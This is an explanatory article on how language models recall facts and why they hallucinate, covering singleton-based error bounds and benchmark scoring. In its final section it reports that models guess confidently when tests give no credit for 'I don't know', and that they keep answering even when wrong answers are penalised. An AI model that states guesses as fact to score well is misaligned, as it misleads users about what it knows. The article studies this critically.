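# How reliable are the facts stored in a language model's weights?

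## How a model recalls a fact and how a database looks one up

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside its neural network. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed while the model answers. During training, the model mostly learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Those documents mention birthplaces, capitals and chemical formulas, so a model that predicts them well can state many facts. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for what a model can state from its weights alone, without searching or reading a document. Much of this knowledge is correct, but the same process also produces hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact.

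The idea of treating the weights as a store of facts goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). The paper tested BERT, a Google model that fills gaps in sentences, on facts with one word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___". A fact counted as known if the model ranked the right word first. On some 34,000 facts from the public database Wikidata, the larger version of BERT succeeded 32.3% of the time, averaged over 41 kinds of relation. A conventional program for extracting facts from text reached 33.8%, but it was given the sentences that express the facts. The test was narrow, since it allowed only one-word answers from a list of about 21,000, but the result was good enough to make the idea worth taking seriously. When BERT was wrong, its answer was generally still of the right type, such as a city where the question called for a city.

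### From a prompt to a probability

Take the prompt "Alan Turing was born in". The model's software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models that researchers often take apart because their weights are public, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Common words are usually one token each, while an unusual surname may need several. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the version of GPT-2 that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined. Leaving out some technical details, a layer changes the vector *x* at position *i* like this:

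$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here ℓ is the layer number. The term *a* comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. The term *m* comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), which works on each position separately. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the vector at "Turing" can accumulate information from one layer to the next.

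After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, the one for "in", by a matrix that yields a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, with scores of 4, 2 and −3. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, which gives about 54.6, 7.4 and 0.05, and divides each by their total to get probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.08%. Because an exponential is never zero, softmax gives every token a positive probability, even a very poor continuation like the third. The probabilities always add up to one.

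The software then chooses a token. It can take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). It appends the choice to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next token. The probability of a full completion is therefore a product, which *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

$$p(x_{t+1:T} \mid x_{1:t}) = \prod_{\tau=t}^{T-1} p(x_{\tau+1} \mid x_{1:\tau})$$

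where the first *t* tokens are the prompt. A product of positive numbers is positive, and so every possible string gets some probability, as Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, stress. Many systems discard the least probable tokens before sampling, which removes the silliest continuations. It does nothing about a false one at the top of the list.

This procedure has no output that means "no such record". "I don't know" is a string of tokens that shares the same fixed total of probability with "London" and "Paris". Holtzman and colleagues found that the models of the time often gave "I don't know" a high enough probability to push a correct but unusually worded answer far down the ranking. The phrase is a common reply to questions of all kinds, so a model that imitates text will give it a high probability whether or not it could have produced the answer. Abstention,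 meaning an answer that declines to state a fact, is therefore another response that a model has to learn when to give.

### Where "London" comes from

The formulas leave open how the score for "London" comes to be high. Most explanations begin with the MLPs. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the computation in such a layer has the form of a memory:

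$$FF(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V$$

Each row of the matrix *K* is a "key", a pattern to compare with the incoming vector *x*. The function *f* typically sets negative matches to zero. Each row of *V* is the "value" belonging to one key, and the layer adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matched *x*. To find out what the keys respond to, the researchers took a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer, picked 160 keys at random, and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one pattern in the passages for every key. One key responded to passages about television shows, another to text ending in a time range.

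A layer's output is a blend of many memories, unlike the table with one fact per row that the term "key-value memory" suggests. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer, or hundreds at once. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top-scoring word was not the top-scoring word of any single memory in it.

The 2023 study of GPT-2 and GPT-J traced this process through a whole query and found three steps. First, taking the Turing prompt as an example, the early MLPs add a wide range of information about Turing to the vector at the last token of his name. Second, information about the relation, "was born in", moves to the final position. Third, attention in the upper layers uses that information to select the relevant attribute from the enriched vector and carry it to the final position, where it raises the score for "London".

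There is good evidence for each step, at least in these two models and on questions they answered correctly. For the name "Iron Man", the enriched vector in GPT-2 favoured words such as "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". When Geva and colleagues switched off a run of early MLPs, the share of subject-related words fell by about 88%, against less than 30% when they switched off attention. In the middle and upper layers, preventing the final position from attending to the name cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the queries to GPT-2, the contribution of at least one attention layer, taken by itself, already ranked the model's eventual answer first. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, a 2026 paper, describes much the same process in idealized form for Michael Jordan, with MLPs first combining features into one for the person and then retrieving associations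 such as playing basketball.

Newer studies suggest that recall differs between models and can depend on scattered layers. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated such experiments on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models behaved as expected, but in models built on Alibaba's Qwen the earliest attention layers contributed more than the MLPs. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process a name before the model can give the right attribute. The set averaged about six layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial embedding, and the layers were often not adjacent. In roughly four cases out of five, the researchers found a different set, deeper in the network, that also worked.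 They found these alternatives by intervening in the computation, so it is unclear whether the models normally use them. Still, they have reason to call the view that facts sit in particular MLP layers "simplistic and misleading".

A model can store facts efficiently even though it spreads each one over many weights. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that language models store facts at about the best rate that information theory permits, and it constructs MLPs that match this rate. But unlike a database, a model has no address for each fact, so a user can't open the entry for Turing to check whether it includes a birthplace.

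### What a database does instead

A database stores each fact at an address where software can find it. Wikidata, which volunteers maintain as a companion to Wikipedia, stores a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Alan Turing, place of birth, London). A query supplies a subject and a relation, and the software returns whatever matches, which may be nothing. An editor who finds a mistake can correct that entry without changing any others. The entry can also name the source of the claim.

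Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, set the two kinds of store side by side. Their comparison comes to this:

| | Language model | Structured database |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Learns from text without human labels | Manual or semi-automatic |
| Schema (the set of relations) | Open-ended | Usually fixed |
| Adding a fact | Difficult, with unpredictable side effects | Easy |
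| Correcting or deleting a fact | Difficult | Easy |
| "Knows what it knows" | No, everything gets a probability | Yes, one can list the contents |
| Separating entities with the same name | Little or none | Common |
| Naming the source of a fact | No | Common |

The first two rows favour the model and the rest favour the database. Razniewski and colleagues illustrated them with examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time. Models have improved greatly since October 2021, so these mistakes aren't representative of what a model gets wrong in December 2026. The examples are still useful because they show the probabilities, and because softmax still works the same way.

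GPT-3 completed "Alan Turing was born in" with "London", which it gave a score of 83%. The answer is correct, but the model predicted it, whereas Wikidata stores it as an entry. For the citizenship of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, the model gave France 67% and Canada 26%. LeCun is a citizen of France and the United States, but the model gave the United States a very low score. Wikidata's entry was incomplete because it listed only his French citizenship, but the model ranked a false country second.

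Turing never married, but GPT-3 continued "Alan Turing married" with "Sara Lavington", at 21%, and "Alan Turing and his wife" with "Sara Turing", his mother's name. Wikidata explicitly listed Turing's spouse as "no value", which means that he had none. A missing entry would mean only that nobody had recorded a spouse, since Wikidata is not treated as complete. People seldom write down whom someone did not marry, so a model's training text rarely contains an equivalent of "no value".

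An error about Turing's death illustrates the last rows of the table. GPT-3 gave the place as Warrington instead of Wilmslow. Razniewski and colleagues suspected that the mistake came from reports about a memorial plaque at 2 Warrington Crescent in London, near Turing's birthplace. They could not confirm this because the model keeps no record of which training documents an answer came from. Even if they had found the source, the model has no single entry for the fact that a curator could correct.

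Databases have weaknesses too. People have to build and clean them, and duplicate entries and mistakes accumulate as they grow. A schema also limits what they can hold. Razniewski and colleagues found that the major databases had no relation for "worked with colleague", yet GPT-3 correctly produced Hugh Alexander and Gordon Welchman when they prompted it for people who had worked with Turing. A model also takes questions in ordinary language, which *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2020) considers one of the main reasons to use one as a knowledge base. A database needs a query in a formal language, and the query fails if the user picks the wrong name for a relation.

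Even a small language model can store millions of facts, though with errors. Heinzerling and Inui trained a network of 125 million weights to memorize Wikidata triples, and it reproduced one million of them with 95% accuracy, or five million with 79%. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) trained models on up to 46 million triples. Their best model, with 13 billion weights, had an F1 score of 81.64% on a sample of those triples (F1 gives credit for partly correct answers). Models of every size did worse on rare facts. A database would have returned all 46 million triples exactly, but a plain lookup could not have supplied facts missing from the data, as the models sometimes did.

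### When several answers share the probability

Often, none of a model's possible answers is clearly the most probable, and this can happen for quite different reasons. The simplest is a near-tie, where one answer is right but the model gives others about the same probability. Petroni and colleagues report that for the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT gave Rome and Florence a log probability of −1.8 each and Naples −1.9, or about 17%, 17% and 15%. The right answer is Florence, so a tiny difference in probability would decide whether a model that always states its first choice got it right.

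LeCun has more than one citizenship, and the two true answers would divide the probability even in a model that had learned both perfectly. The problem is worse for longer lists. By 2021, 73 people had won the Turing Award. GPT-3's completions of "the Turing Award was won by" included two of them, John Hopcroft and Andrew Yao, but also Stuart Shieber, who had not won. Reading further down the ranking adds both true and false names, with no mark where to stop. BERT shows the same weakness. It ranked a right answer first for 74.5% of facts in one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, but for only 24.3% in relations where both sides can have many partners, even though the scoring made allowance for other valid answers.

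Some prompts have no true answer. GPT-3 completed "the first woman on the moon was" with Sally Ride, Eileen Collins and other female astronauts, none of whom has been to the moon. The prompt presupposes that such a woman exists, and softmax has to distribute a total probability of 1 over the possible next tokens whether or not a true answer exists.

A language model can also mix up things that share a name. GPT-3 continued "Turing was a famous" with "mathematician", but also with "computer" and "code", apparently confusing the man with the Turing machine and other things named after him. Wikidata gives each of these its own identifier. Someone still has to decide which one a question is about, but once they have, facts about the others don't get mixed in.

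Finally, a model can split the probability of a single answer among several wordings, which Holtzman and colleagues call surface form competition. In their example, the question is which nation in North America is the most populous. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but when they replaced "USA" with the rare form "U.S. of A.", "Canada" came out ahead. A wrong answer can also come first when the right one appears in its usual wording. Among BERT's completions for the position held by Pope Clement VII, "cardinal" led with a log probability of −2.4, followed by "Pope" at −2.5 and "pope" at −2.6. Together, the two spellings of the right answer have a probability of nearly 16%, against 9% for "cardinal".

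*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a measure, semantic entropy, that partly resolves this last kind of ambiguity. To compute it, one samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the uncertainty over the groups. If ten samples all say in different words that Turing was born in London, they form one group and the uncertainty is zero. But grouping cannot distinguish two true citizenships from one true and one false. That requires knowledge of the world, or at least of the relation in question.

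### Why a probable sentence need not be a true one

GPT-3's 83% is the probability of one continuation of one piece of text, not the probability that Turing was born in London. Other continuations would also have been true, such as that he was born in 1912 or in Maida Vale. Some of the remaining 17% could belong to such answers without reflecting any doubt about the city. Length also affects the figure. Each additional token multiplies the probability of a sentence by a number that is at most one, so a long, accurate statement about Turing's birth will usually be less probable than a short, wrong one.

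Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, trace the confusion to three purposes that a probability over words might serve. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model meant to imitate text should say "heads" as often as people write it in that context, which need not be 60%. A model meant to be right as often as possible should always say "heads", giving it a probability of one. Only a model meant to report the chances of the event itself should give heads 60%. Pretraining, the first stage of training, encourages the first use by fitting the model to the distribution of text. Later stages encourage the second by rewarding good answers, which favours putting all the probability on the best one.

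Even a model that imitated text perfectly would not give the right number, because people do not write down facts in proportion to how often they hold. Wagner and Abend note that language models have tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because hardly anyone writes that a banana is yellow.

There are better measures of a model's confidence in a claim than the probability it gives a particular sentence. *Are language models rational?*, a paper from 2024, proposes asking the model whether the claim is true and adding up the probabilities of all the ways of answering yes. Wagner and Abend would rather have the model state a probability in its answer, as a weather forecaster does. Either number still has to be checked for calibration, the agreement between the probabilities and how often the model is right. Token probabilities are still informative, since Petroni and colleagues found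 that BERT was more often right when it gave its first choice a high probability. But that correlation has to be measured for each model and each kind of question, and a row in a database does not depend on it.

These differences have led to four views: that some false answers are statistically unavoidable, that models guess because tests reward guessing, that individual facts can be corrected in the weights, and that facts should be stored outside the weights.

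## The view that some false answers are statistically unavoidable

Adam Kalai of OpenAI, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech and their colleagues argue that a language model trained on perfectly accurate text would still make false statements. Their argument concerns facts that follow no pattern. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. Someone who hasn't seen the post can't work out whether this is true, but anyone who understands numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523. Kalai and Vempala call facts like the lunch arbitrary and facts like the inequality systematic, and they see no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong.

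A model that imitates text will write about lunches roughly as often as people do. When it makes up a new lunch, the description will almost always be false, because far more lunches could have happened than did. Kalai and Vempala used this reasoning to derive a minimum rate of hallucination, close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Their proof did not include questions or the option to answer "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) added both and derived the result from a more general theorem about errors of every kind.

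### Using a model to sort valid statements from errors

The general theorem rests on the idea that producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognizing one. To compare the two tasks, Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. They divide a finite set of plausible statements into valid statements, *V*, which include "I don't know", and errors, *E*. In their test, half of the statements come from the training distribution, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are errors picked at random.

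For each statement, the classifier looks up the probability that the model gives it. If this is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, the classifier labels the statement valid. Otherwise it labels it an error. The threshold is the probability that each error would get if the model spread everything it had evenly over the errors. Theorem 1 then holds for any model whatever:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

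- err is the model's error rate, the probability that a statement it generates belongs to *E*.
- err<sub>iiv</sub> is the classifier's misclassification rate on the test ("iiv" is short for "is it valid").
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, usually a small fraction.
- δ is the calibration gap. Take all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, and compare their share of the training text with their share of the model's output. The difference is δ.

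The proof deals separately with the classifier's two possible mistakes, accepting an error and rejecting a valid statement. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the classifier accepts it only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. An accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate. For the second mistake, suppose the rejected statements make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. If δ is small, the model also puts about 30% of its probability on statements below the threshold. Very little of that can go to valid statements, since there are only |*V*| of them and each gets at most 1/|*E*|. The rest, still about 30%, goes to errors, which is again about twice the misclassification rate.

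For example, suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and the classifier rejects every date. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the test cases, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0, or about 99.7%. The actual rate, 364/365, is also about 99.7%.

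### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound is useful only if δ is small. There is reason to expect a small δ because pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over the training text, where *p̂*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to the text *x*.

Suppose that statements above the threshold make up 70% of the training text but only 60% of the model's output, so that δ is 0.1. Now multiply the model's probability for each of these statements by a factor *s* slightly greater than 1, and rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to one. The loss falls, and its initial slope is exactly δ:

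$$\delta = \left|\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}_s)\right|_{s=1}$$

A model with a large δ can therefore be improved easily, and any network flexible enough to allow that improvement should finish pretraining with δ near zero. This is a much weaker requirement than matching the training text exactly. Even a model that gives every plausible statement the same probability has a δ of zero.

Some evidence suggests that real models behave this way. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers. Kalai and Vempala, who reprint the graphs, point out that calibration on such an exam differs from the kind their proof requires.

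### Facts that appear only once

To get a figure from Theorem 1, one must know how often the classifier fails. For arbitrary facts, that depends on how much of the world's text concerns facts the model has never seen. Alan Turing found a way to estimate such a quantity, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. For example, a sample might contain ten mentions of birthdays, eight of Einstein's and one each of two obscure people's. Removing one mention of Einstein's birthday leaves the fact in the sample, but removing either of the other two mentions does not. Two of the ten mentions were therefore new relative to the rest, so the chance that the next mention will be of somebody new is about 20%. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

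Kalai and colleagues apply the same estimate to questions. A singleton is a question that the training data answer exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by *N*, the number of training examples. They assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The training text gives either that answer or "I don't know". Theorem 3 states that, with a probability of at least 99%, any training method will produce a model for which

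$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here min|*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 above it is the number of valid responses to a question, the correct answer and "I don't know". The term with *N* accounts for random variation in which examples end up in the training data.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that a model's output can't depend on answers absent from its training data. Those answers can therefore be treated as if they were drawn after training ended. On average, any classifier will then be wrong half the time about the unseen questions, and the factor of 2 in Theorem 1 doubles that half to nearly all of the missing mass.

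Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays. If the singleton rate is 20%, *N* = 100 million and δ = 0, the second term is 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points, and the third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 1.46 points. The model must therefore err on at least 20 − 0.55 − 1.46, or about 18.0%, of questions. The theorem also gives an upper bound for a calibrated model that memorizes every answer it has seen and guesses at random on the rest. Here that model errs on at most about 20.1% of questions, so the minimum is close to what a model can achieve. The minimum is lower for smaller samples, falling to 7.7% at *N* = 1 million.

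Country capitals, by contrast, each appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is zero and the bound is negative. The theorem therefore does not imply any errors about capitals, and models rarely get them wrong.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, because a calibrated model abstains only about as often as its training text does. It still has to produce a date for the remaining questions, including those whose answers it has never seen. More text may not help much either. Kalai and Vempala note that in many large collections the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. They expect to find such items in sources like the minutes of public meetings, and developers create more of them by removing duplicate documents.

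The 18% is an average over questions as they occur in the training text, but real users ask a different mix. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the mix differs. This seems right for unusual questions, but someone who mostly asks about famous people should see fewer errors.

### Systems that escape the bound

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never makes an error. This is consistent with the theorem because such a model is badly calibrated. If the training text gives an answer to 90% of questions, the model's δ is 0.9, and subtracting that from the singleton rate leaves no minimum error rate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the *Nature* article, describe a more useful exception. A program with a question-and-answer database and a calculator could answer the questions those tools cover and otherwise say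 "I don't know". They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained.

The view is therefore narrower than its popular versions. It allows that later training can reduce errors by making the model abstain more, though this makes the model less calibrated. Whether developers reward a model for abstaining is a separate matter.

Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, kept most of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions but dropped calibration, and found that any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate. If the model spreads that probability widely, nearly all of it goes to falsehoods, because there are so many of them. If it concentrates the probability on a few unseen statements, it has no way of choosing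 the true ones. In their framework, a model can avoid hallucination completely only by producing nothing outside its training data.

This result depends heavily on assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but it would rule out scientific discovery. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, instead assumed that some unseen statements are more plausible than others. They then trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects, and checked the proposals against results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on data with more singletons made more correct discoveries. So new truths also come from the missing mass, and the number of errors per new truth depends on how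 much the known facts reveal about the unknown ones.

### Errors that singletons do not explain

Invented citations are among the best-known hallucinations, and Theorem 3 does not explain them. A typical paper's title appears on a personal page, in a CV, in several indexes and in other papers' references, so the singleton rate for titles should be low. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the model is a poor fit for the task, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. Kalai and Vempala had earlier suggested limited capacity, because the weights must also store much else. Another possibility is that the weights contain the title but the model fails to recall it.

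Theorem 1 covers errors caused by poor fit. The *Nature* article's example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. The model makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after the same words with "He", because both end in "out of". If both are equally common, it must choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. Counting letters is a more recent example. In ten trials reported in the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it receives tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before it answers, correctly counted one.

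For citations, "poor fit" is closer to a label than an explanation. Nobody has derived a predicted rate of invented references from it, as one can for birthdays from the singleton rate. Any error can be counted as a misclassification under Theorem 1, so it is hard to see how a particular hallucination could be evidence against the theorem. The singleton relation is the part of the view that yields predictions that could easily prove false.

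### Tests of the singleton relation

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first direct test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records that listed two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. By changing how often records repeated, they varied the share of singletons from 0% to 100%. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with that share, from about 0% to about 50%. This slope is half what one might expect from the singleton rate alone, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate.

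They then fine-tuned four small T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies. Fewer singletons again meant fewer hallucinations. They also tested the other half of the theory by deliberately miscalibrating models. Late in the smallest model's training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, which made it overconfident about those people, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. The timing of the repetition mattered in ways the theory does not predict. For the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

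This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, though not for a precise formula. Miao and Kearns did not try to estimate the strength of the relation because it varied so much between models and datasets. The study also isn't fully independent, since Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions and list "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech as reviewers.

Das and Srivastava repeated the bigram experiment and then tried models of several sizes on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new statements closely tracked the share that judges rejected. The judges decided only whether a text could be a review and did not check facts. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for modern language models.

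The one result from current models is weak evidence against the singleton relation. It concerns SNOMED CT, a catalogue that gives each medical concept a code number as arbitrary as the birthdays in *Nature*. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) compared how often models invented a code with how common the concept was in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. The correlation was −0.04, so rare concepts fared only very slightly worse. But the singleton relation depends on how often a code appears in a model's training data. A concept's frequency in discharge summaries reveals little about that, because doctors write "hypertension" without its code number.

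### The claim that every possible model must hallucinate

A broader argument does not depend on calibration or training data. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use diagonalization, the method Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models and all possible questions, then define the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to question n is instead defined to differ from the answers of models 1 through n, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

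The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on whether a model will get a birthday wrong, because it uses a ground truth constructed to contradict the models. It also defines any failure to give the one correct output as a hallucination, including an answer of "I don't know".

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but reply that infinitely many errors can still be very rare. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and each later question half as often as the one before. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth is wrong about infinitely many, yet users will see an error only about once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of an error as small as one likes. Their proof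 uses a program that memorizes questions and answers, and the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. The proof is therefore no more practical than the argument it answers, but it shows that Xu and colleagues have not identified the cause of the errors people actually encounter. The result is also compatible with Theorem 3, since data that covered nearly every question people ask would leave almost no missing mass.

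### What would count against the view

The theorems are proved, so evidence can only bear on whether they describe real models. They set a minimum error rate, so a model that gets a capital wrong doesn't contradict them. A commercial chatbot that rarely invents birthdays doesn't contradict them either, because later training may have taught it to abstain and raised its miscalibration, δ, which lowers the minimum.

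A base model with a small measured δ would count against this view if it answered questions about arbitrary facts and was wrong clearly less often than the singleton rate allows. Either the facts would be less arbitrary than they seemed, or some other assumption would fail in practice. It would also count against the view if changing the share of singletons in a large model's training data, with δ held fixed, left its hallucination rate unchanged. Both tests are hard to run. Developers of commercial models rarely release their training data, as Das and Srivastava point out, and Kalai and Vempala think it may be infeasible to measure calibration over facts outside artificial settings because a single fact can be worded in so many ways.

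## The view that models guess because tests reward guessing

Training after pretraining could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know, and Kalai and colleagues see no reason in principle why it couldn't eliminate hallucinations. Yet when they asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, they got three different wrong answers, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Their explanation, in the second half of the *Nature* article, is that developers choose between models and training methods largely by test scores, and most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

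### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Let *p* be the chance that the model's best guess is right. Then the expected scores are

$$E[\text{guess}] = p\cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p$$

$$E[\text{abstain}] = 0 < p$$

The chance *p* can't be zero, because one of a finite number of plausible answers must be right. Even a model with no information about a person's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right if it answers "September 10". A guess never scores less than an abstention on any question, so guessing is what game theorists call a dominant strategy.

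Now suppose that each wrong answer costs *L* points. A guess is worth *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, and an abstention is still worth zero. The guess is better if *p*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*, that is, if

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The table shows how this rule applies to a guess with a 60% chance of being right under each of the four penalties that Kalai and colleagues used.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Average score of a 60% guess | Better choice |
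|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Guess |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving *t* points for an abstention and nothing for an error. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* restores the scale of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*L* for an error.

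Exams for people have long used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the rule in the question itself, which makes it an "open rubric" question. A model can then guess freely when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high.

### How common tests score "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten influential tests from four leaderboards. Nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. They included GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam; SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one that contains errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score less than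 a partly invented answer.

Test scores affect a model's weights indirectly, because developers keep the data and training methods that raise the scores. A method that turns many wrong answers into abstentions will usually also lose a few right answers, and an accuracy leaderboard shows only that loss.

### The SimpleQA experiment

To see whether this happens with current methods, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple one on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The researchers kept the first answer if the two agreed and replaced it with "I don't know" if they didn't. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026, first with the plain questions and then with a scoring rule added to each.

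The table gives each result without the consistency check and then with it. The wrong-answer figures follow from the published scores by subtraction.

| Model | Right, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
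| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For GPT-5, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers but cut plain accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and it also helped the other three models.

At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model gave were right, although the question included an instruction to abstain below that level of confidence. The models abstained more as the threshold rose in all but one case, but they still answered too often.

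The experiment supports penalties more clearly than it supports telling models about them. Even when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The case for open rubrics rests partly on the result at zero penalty, where GPT-5's accuracy went from 0.50 to 0.51 instead of falling. But abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so the researchers replaced the check there with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers, and the small gain didn't come from abstaining.

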